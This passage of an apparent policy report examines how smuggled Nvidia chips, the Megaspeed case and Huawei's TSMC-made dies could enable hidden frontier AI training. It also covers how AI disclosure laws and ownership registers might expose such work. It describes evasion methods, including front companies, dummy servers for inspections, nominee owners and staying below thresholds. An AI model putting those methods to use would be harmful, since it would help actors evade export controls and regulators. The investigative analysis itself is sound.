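Megaspeed rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, and Bloomberg has called it the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. From 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a C4ADS study, gives the same total but counts from 2022.

Megaspeed began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) uses the Singapore register to trace its later ownership. In March 2023 it took its present name and passed to Huang Le Limited. That November a newly formed company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. Tan Yong Pong is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. Kondi cautiously concludes that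 the ultimate beneficial owners may have ties to China, which is reasonable on this evidence.

The register is also a poor guide to who ran the company. It lists Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, as a director for only eight months in 2023. Yet US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed later said she had left on 30 August 2025. Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official that she was less important at Megaspeed than she had claimed.

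#### The missing chips

Suspicion grew because Megaspeed seemed too small for its purchases. Senator Cotton's office (2025), summarising a press investigation, described near-empty offices in Singapore and Malaysia and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. That was 50,000 fewer than it had imported.

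As another rough check, 136,000 chips would need nearly 200 megawatts for the computing equipment alone at the H100 figure used earlier, and newer chips would need more. Internal records list a Malaysian lease for 96 megawatts, a proposed 100-megawatt site due in 2026, and some smaller leases. It is therefore plausible that many of the chips had nowhere to run in 2025. They could have been in a warehouse or have left the country.

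Nvidia's explanation of where Megaspeed's chips are has changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had found the missing hardware in further warehouses, but gave no number. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they held no Megaspeed equipment. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports these replies. Nvidia's assurances about this customer deserve less weight than an outside count would.

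Even so, nobody has publicly shown that the 50,000 chips reached China. Epoch AI includes them in its total of diverted or missing chips, but its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

#### A purchase after the ban

Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, though the Commerce Department has since let Nvidia send replacement parts. Malaysian trade records nevertheless show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025.

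Internal Megaspeed records suggest where the chips in the trade records came from. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters analysis of the internal records carried by The Straits Times, describes a July 2025 order for 249 GB300 "computing modules" at $804 million. The supplier was Aivres, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. If each module is a standard rack of 72 chips, the order comes to 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each, which matches the price in the trade records. Reuters could not establish which orders the suppliers fulfilled, but the match in price and quantity makes it likely that most of this one arrived. If it did, a ban by Nvidia on its own sales to Megaspeed would have done little, because Megaspeed could still buy from a server maker.

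The records total $13.3 billion, much more than the $4.6 billion of imports. This total should not replace the import figure because its 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 include deposits, loans, leases, amendments and transfers between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, and some of them overlap.

#### What the investigations have found

The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received little. Public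 Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no charges as of 1 December 2026.

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Its rule cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion. This is not a finding that diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance with export controls. It did not answer The Straits Times' questions about the listing.

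### What Chinese purchasing records show

Investigators can also start with Chinese buyers who publish their purchases. For *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS searched contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes issued between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. It found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, often within large orders for many products. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One state telecommunications institute, for example, awarded a contract for four A100s to run what it called a communications management platform.

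For the same study, Kondi used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 450 chips at $30,000 each.

Kondi says that these figures almost certainly understate the real flow, since the contracts cover about six months and the study counts only chips that the documents name. That seems right for the total, but the contracts are weaker evidence about any single chip. The A100 was legal to export to China until October 2022, so a university that buys one in 2025 may be getting one that was exported legally. The examples also include a tender that a university had not yet awarded. Trade data has a different bias because it omits chips that smugglers label as something else.

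Costello (2026) supports the general finding with a larger sample. He examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records for the corporate-data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies linked to them, including shell companies. Many of the records openly named Nvidia products. His study and C4ADS's are not fully independent, because C4ADS also used WireScreen's data to identify some companies' owners.

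### Ordering the silicon itself

Huawei appears to have obtained AI chips by a different route, through another company's orders to TSMC. US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found that TSMC had made its die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the die. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

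Sophgo designed and sold its own chips, so TSMC had good reason to expect orders from it. It was a real business like Matrix Churchill, not a shell like Janford, and a check of its address or website would have found nothing wrong. A closer look at the chip design might have revealed a problem, because a company that sells modest processors has little use for a very large AI die.

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Each is roughly a third as fast as an H100. If Huawei could turn all of them into working processors, they would match about 650,000 H100s, close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The real figure is lower because some dies will have failed and each needs scarce high-speed memory. Even so, one front company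 buying from TSMC may have supplied as much computing power as hundreds of smugglers.

### How the schemes work and what gives them away

The alleged schemes to smuggle Nvidia chips follow a similar pattern. A customer or broker in China sends money to a company abroad that has no obvious connection to it. That company buys servers as a domestic customer, or orders them for a business in Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore that claims to be the end user. The servers then go to Hong Kong or the mainland under new paperwork. The front also needs equipment to show anyone who comes to inspect. The smuggler's order for 2,400 H100s mentioned earlier was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly kept dummy servers for inspections.

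The ways the schemes came to light varied much more. Megaspeed had been buying from Nvidia's partners for about two years when its imports exceeded what its known data centres could hold. The buyer in the Super Micro case also ordered more than it could use. The Thai orders stopped because an attempt to find the customer failed, and a laboratory identified the Huawei dies with a microscope. The universities published the evidence themselves. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how agents first noticed Janford, although a search for houses it had sold would have found none.

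Comparing a company's chip purchases with its data centre capacity is the most promising of these tests for a large operation, because 200 megawatts of power is much harder to fake than a website. The test does not catch a company like Sophgo, whose goods leave the factory as loose chips and need no data centre until much later.

### Are the quantities large enough for a frontier model?

Most of the proved or charged cases involve far too few chips for the 10^26 FLOP run described earlier. The table shows how long each set of chips would take at the same 40 percent utilisation. These times assume that one developer has all the chips and can connect them, which is generous. The Super Micro figure converts dollars into H100-equivalents at the average rate in Epoch AI's table of cases.

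| Case | Status | Quantity | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese university contracts | Research finding | 56 chips, counted as A100s | about 450 years |
| Janford | Charged | 400 A100s | about 63 years |
| Hao Global | Guilty plea | 1,776 chips, counted as H100s | about 4.5 years |
| Super Micro, April and May 2025 | Charged | $510 million, about 29,000 H100-equivalents | about 100 days |
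| Megaspeed, missing from Nvidia's count | Under investigation | 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100-equivalents | about 26 days |
| Megaspeed, all known imports | Under investigation | 136,000 chips, counted as H100s | about 3 weeks |

The jump in the middle of the table matters most for concealed development. An operation the size of Janford is too small to matter, and even a hundred of them, perfectly coordinated, would need more than seven months for a 10^26 FLOP run. But if the indictment is right about Super Micro, enough hardware for such a run reached China in two months of 2025. A developer who put those servers together promptly could have finished two, perhaps three, such runs by the time prosecutors announced the charges ten months later.

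Nothing in the public record shows that any developer has used chips bought through front companies for concealed frontier AI development. Prosecutors had little reason to find out, because they charge people with illegal exports and, as FDD observes, such cases are not about how the chips are later used. An investigator looking for hidden AI development therefore has to go beyond the court papers and trace what happened to the chips after they were exported.

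Selling smuggled chips is not illegal inside China, and the market there suggests that many of them are spread among small buyers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. With 300 H100s, the same run would take about 27 years, so these buyers are more likely to be running finished models, adapting existing ones or doing university research. A developer could try to gather a large cluster from these sellers, but it would need about a hundred orders of that size, and sellers who talk to journalists could expose it.

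Supply to one customer looks different, and the Megaspeed records contain the best example so far. They repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, as a customer for computing services. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about $3.45 million per unit in each case, under an agreement that runs to 2028. Megaspeed's July order cost $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million with the extra components. On these figures, Apex deposited roughly the full price of the machines it was going to rent. BIS added Apex to the Entity List together with Megaspeed.

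If the units are 72-chip racks and the two entries do not overlap, the units would hold about 76,000 Blackwell chips, several times as many as the 10^26 FLOP run needs. None of those chips would have to enter China. The two companies made the agreement before the remote-access rule of November 2026, when US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Reuters could not confirm that the machines arrived or who used them. Alibaba develops AI models openly, but a hidden developer would want the same arrangement, in which a supplier with another name buys the hardware and the customer pays through a subsidiary.

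## Checking what AI developers must declare

Prosecutors in the chip cases mostly did not need to establish who was training a model. Several governments now require developers of large enough models to identify themselves in filings under their own names. Some of these filings are public and are an easy place to start, although a developer hiding behind a front may lie in its filing or never file.

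### Duties to notify, publish and register

The European Union requires the earliest declaration. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of the provider knowing that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate computing power well in advance, so a provider can know before training ends. The notification has to show that the model meets the condition, which will usually mean giving a compute figure.

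A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting the model on the market. The representative must keep the technical documentation and the provider's contact details, and cooperate with the Commission. Even a foreign developer is therefore linked to a name and address in the EU, though the representative may be a small firm that knows little about its client.

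California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text reproduced by the legal database AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developer must publish a short report on its website when it releases the model. Heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

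New York's RAISE Act copies these definitions and adds a register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list every name the developer trades under, its main address and its offices in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the developer, or did in the past five years. If either is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50 percent, so the statement need not name an owner with 40 percent. The developer must file again if ownership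 of the model changes hands, and the state publishes the names of developers that have filed.

New York is still building the staff to run this system. Governor Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). That unit was still hiring. For the first year or so, officials will probably have to accept most forms without checking them.

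Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. The law also requires annual independent audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a first in the United States. Auditors can examine records that a form leaves out, but only at companies that have declared themselves.

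The federal government once asked for more than any of the states. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training above 10^26 operations. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whatever they planned to use it for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, plus fast networking. At the 16-bit speed used earlier, that is about 101,000 H100s, so the owner of the 29,000-chip cluster from the earlier estimate would not have had to report the cluster.

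President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as Caputo records. Ansari instead attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which came three days later and dealt with policies left over from the old order. Congress has not replaced the revoked order. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release. The bill lapses if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

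| Law | Who receives what, and when | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | Commission, within two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53, above 10^26 | Public, at release; emergency office, every three months | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
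| New York RAISE Act, above 10^26 | As in California, plus an ownership statement to a state office | $1,000 a day for the statement; $1 million, then $3 million, for other violations | Registration open, in force 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110, above 10^26 | Commerce Department, on a continuing basis | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |

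Release reports in California and New York cover matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and release date. But neither state requires the developer to give the details an investigator would most like to know, such as the amount of computation, the location of the machines and the name of the company that owns them. A developer could therefore file a complete and truthful report that doesn't help an investigator count chips. New York could require these details without new legislation, because its law lets the office decide what else the disclosure statement must contain.

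### Who has to file? An invented case

Suppose Alder, a private holding company with $2 billion in revenue, pays for a model. Its subsidiary Birch, which has no revenue, trains the model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on rented chips in New York. Cedar, an unrelated software company, then sells it in Europe and the United States under its own brand.

Under the California and New York laws, the developer is the person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model and who used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power. Birch plainly qualifies, and it is a large developer because Alder's revenue is counted with its own. Alder may also be a developer if it ordered the training run, but a parent company that only supplied money could reasonably argue that it did not initiate the training.

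Cedar probably has no obligations under either state's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets the New York law as excluding companies that only use, deploy, license or host other people's models. The release report would therefore appear on Birch's website, while customers see only Cedar's name. Birch has to publish the report by the time it gives Cedar the model, because both states count making a model available to a third party as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

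The answer is different under the EU definition, where a provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If Cedar commissioned the model, Cedar is the natural provider. If Birch finished the model first and then licensed it to Cedar in Europe, Birch may have been the one to place it on the market. Because this could be disputed, an investigator should search for both names.

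If the group keeps the model in-house, the EU duty mostly stops applying because nobody has placed the model on the market, though building it into the group's own product for European customers would normally count as doing so. Birch no longer has to publish a release report in California or New York, but as a large developer it must still provide both states with a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. It must also register in New York, where it trained the model.

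| Law | Cedar releases the model | The group keeps the model in-house |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cedar if it commissioned the model, otherwise probably Birch | Usually nobody |
| California SB 53 | Birch, possibly Alder | Birch, possibly Alder |
| New York RAISE Act | Birch, possibly Alder | Birch, possibly Alder |
| Executive Order 14110, before revocation | Birch | Birch |

All of this assumes that officials know Alder controls Birch. If Alder hides its control behind nominee owners, Birch appears to have no revenue and so no longer looks like a large developer. On paper, it then doesn't have to register with New York or send risk summaries to either state. If it also keeps the model in-house, it has nothing to file until a serious safety incident, which it must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states also reserve their main civil penalties for large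 developers. Because hiding its ownership can make a company appear exempt from most of the duties, checking a filing also means tracing the filer's owners.

Some developers fall outside the duties without lying. A laboratory funded by investors can spend billions and still have revenue below $500 million. Governments are also largely exempt, because the final text of the RAISE Act limits "person" to individuals and nongovernmental bodies (New York State Senate, 2026). The Act also does not apply to a model that nobody develops, deploys or operates in New York.

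### When does a missing filing mean something?

If Birch files nothing, it may have trained no model, one too small to declare, or one outside the law's reach. It may also be hiding a model it was required to declare. An official who has only the filings cannot tell which is true.

Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify that developers disclosed every relevant training run. The UK relies on voluntary agreements. Caputo expects Article 51 to work in practice only because the authorities already know the few companies at the frontier. That is enough for OpenAI, whose next model is widely anticipated, but it doesn't help with Birch.

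Officials can learn from a missing filing once they can compare the filings with a second list, built from records that the developer did not write. This list would name the owners of large stocks of chips and the largest customers of cloud providers. The EU, California and New York laws do not create such a list, and the federal cluster-reporting duty that would have supplied part of it no longer exists.

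1. **Collect the filings.** Take New York's list of registered developers, the release reports on company websites and the notifications to the Commission. Add each filer's subsidiaries, parents and trading names.
2. **List the machines.** Record each large group of chips with its owner, its operator and its main tenants, using sales records, data-centre leases and cloud providers' customer records.
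3. **Set a cut-off.** A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days at 40 percent utilisation, or 8,000 chips for a year. At the 56 percent that one small project achieved, about 5,700 would do, so the lower figure is the safer cut-off.
4. **Match the two lists.** Cross off the machines that a known developer has declared or that have a documented other use, such as serving finished models to customers.
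5. **Look at both remainders.** Some clusters will have no filer. Some filers may have no cluster large enough for the model they declared, which suggests that a machine or a supplier is missing from the list.
6. **Ask for an explanation and test it.** If an owner answers that its chips only serve customers, it should be able to produce the customers.

At the 10^26 threshold this is manageable. A cluster of 8,000 H100s draws about 12 megawatts before cooling, and the 2023 estimate cited earlier was that about 500 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. The number is surely higher now, but most of those sites will have ordinary explanations. The EU threshold is much harder to police this way because it is a tenth as high, so 800 H100s, or 100 servers, can reach it in a year. The smuggler's order described earlier was for 2,400 H100s, three times that number.

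With at least 136,000 imported chips, Megaspeed would have been near the top of any such list but would have had no filing as a developer. It probably didn't have to file, because it rents machines to others. The comparison would have identified Megaspeed as a company worth questioning, but investigators would still have needed to find out who was renting its machines.

The procedure has two serious weaknesses. A large developer can run an undeclared project on machines that officials have already accounted for as its own. A smaller one can spread its work among several customers or sites so that each stays under the cut-off. Counting chips can't catch either evasion, because every machine is on the list and the violation is in how it is used. Smuggled chips may be missing from the list altogether, but that should at least show up as a gap between the chips sold and the chips listed.

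### Is disclosure worth the trouble?

The best argument for these duties is that they make concealment itself an offence. A prosecutor who can show that a large developer trained a frontier model in New York and failed to register does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone meant harm. False information in the disclosure statement also carries a penalty. California's law is weaker here because its ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety framework, so a lie about who owns the company may fall outside it.

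The penalties are small, however. At $1,000 a day, a year without registration costs $365,000. With the $1 million fine for a first violation, the total is about 1 percent of the $105 million to $175 million it would cost to rent chips for the run. A developer with a strong reason to hide would willingly pay that. The EU's €15 million fine is more serious for a front with no turnover, and a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would hurt a large company. Exposure may deter developers more than any of these fines, at least if they run a business that needs customers.

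Filing duties also give insiders something more definite to report than a company's secrecy. If an engineer at Birch knows that the run passed 10^26 operations and that Alder owns the company, and Birch is not on New York's public list, an official can check the engineer's claim in an afternoon. California protects some employees who report violations.

Honest filings also help by shortening the list of unexplained clusters. OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 equalled about 13 percent of everything Nvidia had sold by then. If a company of that size declares its work truthfully, and investigators are right to believe it, they can spend their time on other clusters.

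Cost is a weak objection to registration. New York's form is short, and only developers in groups with more than $500 million in revenue have to complete it, though they also pay for the office that reads it. Annual audits like those in Illinois will cost more. The cost of the independent list is harder to justify, because much of the work would fall on cloud and data-centre companies that train no frontier models themselves.

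Trade secrets are a better objection. California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect them, provided that they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. This seems a fair compromise if the company is honest, but it lets a dishonest company choose what to hide and hold the unredacted evidence itself. The independent list would be more sensitive than any single filing, because competitors and foreign intelligence services could learn from it how much computing power everyone has. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would help officials notice a developer that reports to one state and not another, but it would also give more people access to trade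 secrets.

The most serious objection is that a fixed threshold goes out of date. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold has stayed the same while frontier training runs have grown, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 FLOP. Without such a change, the Commission will receive more and more notifications about models well behind the frontier. Better methods also reach the same capability with less computation. If they halved the requirement every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would need a quarter of that in 2027. It would still be above the EU threshold, but California and New York would no longer count it as a frontier model.

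Caputo argues that thresholds may fail because companies are turning from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, to other sources of capability. His suggestion in January 2025 that pretraining was hitting a wall now looks wrong. California and New York also count reinforcement learning, the main training method behind the "reasoning" models he had in mind, toward their thresholds. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a harder problem, and Ansari lists it among the ways around a threshold. A developer that wants to hide can also stay just below any published threshold.

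California's legislature seems to have anticipated some of this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, partly so that someone other than the developer can verify them. A threshold in chip-hours would be easier for an outsider to verify than one in FLOP, because a cloud provider already counts chip-hours for billing and can do so without seeing the model.

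## Tracing a company to its real owners

Suppose an official suspects that Birch, an invented company, is hiding its parent, Alder. The official has to identify Alder and then the people behind it. The obvious place to look is a beneficial-ownership register, where companies name the people who own or control them. Many countries have built such registers in the past decade, but the United States gave up most of its own in 2026.

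### How a register works

A company reports its own beneficial owners, often through the agent who set it up. Most laws define these owners by two tests. The ownership test covers anyone who holds about a quarter or more of the company's shares or votes, directly or through other companies. The control test covers people who hold less but still run the company, for example because they can appoint most of the board or because the registered shareholders have agreed to follow their instructions. If nobody meets either test, many countries let the company name a senior manager instead, which meets the filing requirement but gives an investigator little information.

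People who want to hide their ownership of a company can easily stay below a 25 percent threshold. Five friends with 20 percent each own the whole company together, but none of them meets the ownership test. Four owners with exactly 25 percent each will appear in a register that covers "25 percent or more" but not in one that covers "more than 25 percent". The control test should catch people who act together, but the company applies the test to itself, and the registrar can't see a private side agreement.

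Some registrars check identity documents, while others accept filings without checking them. Even a good check confirms only that the named person exists, so a nominee, who holds shares or a board seat on someone else's behalf, can pass it. Anyone can search some registers, but only the authorities and a few others can search the rest.

An ordinary company register lists directors and often the legal shareholders, which may themselves be companies. In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's register led only to another company, Swiftdata.

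### The United States exempts its own companies

The Corporate Transparency Act became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto. It required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that kept the reports in a non-public database. Filing began in January 2024, stopped and restarted as courts disagreed about the law, and ended for American companies in March 2025. A final rule made their exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026) puts the number of companies that originally had to file at about 32 million. About 20,000 still do.

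Those 20,000 companies were formed abroad and then registered to do business in a US state. They must name their foreign owners but not their American ones. Any company formed in the United States is exempt, whoever owns it, so a foreign developer can avoid naming its owner by forming a new company in Texas instead of registering its existing one there. Janford Realtor and Hao Global, the American companies in the smuggling cases, would not have to file anything today.

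FinCEN also plans to delete much of what it collected. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) describes a one-time deletion of Americans' records, which FinCEN will identify by signs such as a US passport or driver's licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the deletion also covers information associated with domestic companies. If so, the foreign owners of American companies would probably disappear from the database.

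The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the rule and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether FinCEN had already begun the deletion. Any official with access should search the database now. The database will help most with older fronts, because an American company formed after March 2025 never had to file.

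That leaves banks as the main official source. They must still identify the owners of most companies that open an account, but FinCEN loosened this duty too. Morrison Foerster reports that since February 2026, a bank need only identify them when the customer first opens an account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on earlier information, or when its own risk procedures require it. If a front quietly changes owners after opening its account, the bank may still have the old owner on file.

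### Europe and the chip-trading hubs

From 2018, EU law required countries to open their ownership registers to the public. The EU Court of Justice struck that requirement down on 22 November 2022, in a case about Luxembourg's register. It held that public access to owners' details seriously interfered with their privacy and went further than fighting money laundering required. Luxembourg and several other countries promptly closed public access.

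The EU rewrote its rules on disclosing company ownership in 2024. Directive 2024/1640 gave countries until 10 July 2026 to open their ownership registers to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists, researchers and companies about to do business with the firm in question. A server maker checking a new customer might qualify, but only if its interest concerns money laundering or a related crime. Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, sets a common ownership threshold of 25 percent or more and lets the European Commission lower it for riskier kinds of company.

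Britain, by contrast, kept its register free and open to anyone. For years its registrar, Companies House, accepted filings largely without checking them. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it the power to query and reject suspicious ones. New directors and owners have had to verify their identity since November 2025, and existing ones were due to do so over the following 12 months.

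The four hubs that recur in the chip cases all have ownership rules, but none lets the public search for beneficial owners. The table lists their rules as of 2025.

| Place | Ownership test | Who keeps the record | Who can see the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25%, foreign companies only | FinCEN | Authorities, some banks |
| European Union | 25% | National registers | Authorities, banks, people with a legitimate interest |
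| United Kingdom | More than 25% | Companies House | Anyone |
| Singapore | 25% | The company and a central register | Authorities |
| Malaysia | 20% | The company and the Companies Commission | Mainly authorities |
| Hong Kong | 25% | The company | Law enforcement, on demand |
| United Arab Emirates | 25% | The company and its local registrar | Authorities |

Hong Kong's system is the weakest of these for an investigator. Each company keeps its own list of its real owners, and there is no central copy to compare it with, so a front could rewrite the list just before an inspection. In the Emirates, it is hard to know whom to ask, because dozens of free zones license companies and many have their own registrar. Since June 2025, Singapore's public records have offered one useful clue by marking which directors and shareholders are nominees, though only the authorities can see whom they act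 for.

### Do the checks work?

The best evidence on identity checks comes from *Global Shell Games*, for which the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tried to buy anonymous companies. They emailed more than 3,700 firms that form and sell companies, sending more than 7,400 messages across 182 countries. They used 21 fictitious identities, according to a guest post by one of the three, also titled *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014). Some of the invented customers looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or people raising money for terrorists.

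In 48 percent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for no identity documents at all. A buyer needs only one careless firm, and if the replies were independent, a buyer who received ten would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one firm that asked for no documents.

*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms complied less when the customer offered to pay extra. Firms replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but those that did reply were less careful. Mentioning international law made no significant difference overall. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a related study of 1,639 firms, found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied less than firms in tax havens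 or developing countries. An investigator therefore shouldn't scrutinize a company less just because it was formed in Delaware or London.

These results have limits. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) dates the first round of emails to 2011 and 2012, before most of today's registers existed. A firm that answered an email without asking for documents might still have asked for them before completing a sale. The percentages also leave out firms that never replied, which may have been the careful ones.

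An ownership register is unreliable when nobody checks the filings, as Britain's shows. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 owners on it who were supposedly under two years old, and five people who together appeared to control more than 6,000 companies. Most of the infants' ages were probably typing errors that the filing software could have rejected, but the five people look more like nominees.

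A second British register covers foreign companies that own land, which makes it relevant to data centres. *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), a study by researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick, found that essential ownership information was missing or closed to the public for 71 percent of the properties held by overseas companies. Much of this was lawful because the rules at the time kept the people behind trusts out of public view.

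Both British studies could detect only absurd or missing entries, so they don't show how many plausible entries are false. Measuring that would require independently tracing the owners of randomly chosen companies. A well-funded developer could easily find an adult with a clean record to sign a false but plausible filing. The registers are still of some use against such a developer, because a false filing is usually an offence, which gives the person who signed it a reason to cooperate with prosecutors.

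### The Affiliates Rule

Ownership matters directly under American export controls. Before September 2025, the Entity List's restrictions covered only the named firm and any branches that were not legally separate from it, so a subsidiary could keep buying until BIS listed it too.

BIS tried to stop this with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. It restricts any foreign company that listed parties own 50 percent or more of, directly or indirectly, alone or together. In an example from the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), two listed firms own 35 and 15 percent of a third company, which is restricted because their stakes add up to 50 percent. The restriction also applies to any foreign company that the third company owns at least half of.

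An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much. If it can't, it must seek a licence unless an exception applies. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake about ownership is still a violation. A large minority stake or a shared director doesn't trigger the restriction, but it is a red flag that calls for more checks. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that control without ownership doesn't trigger the restriction either.

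The Affiliates Rule also leaves out companies formed in the United States, which FinCEN has exempted too. A listed Chinese firm could therefore own all of a new company in California without the rule restricting that company or FinCEN learning who owned it. As with Janford, the company would need a licence only to send the chips abroad. This worry is realistic because Aivres, the Californian company that apparently supplied Megaspeed, has Chinese ownership links.

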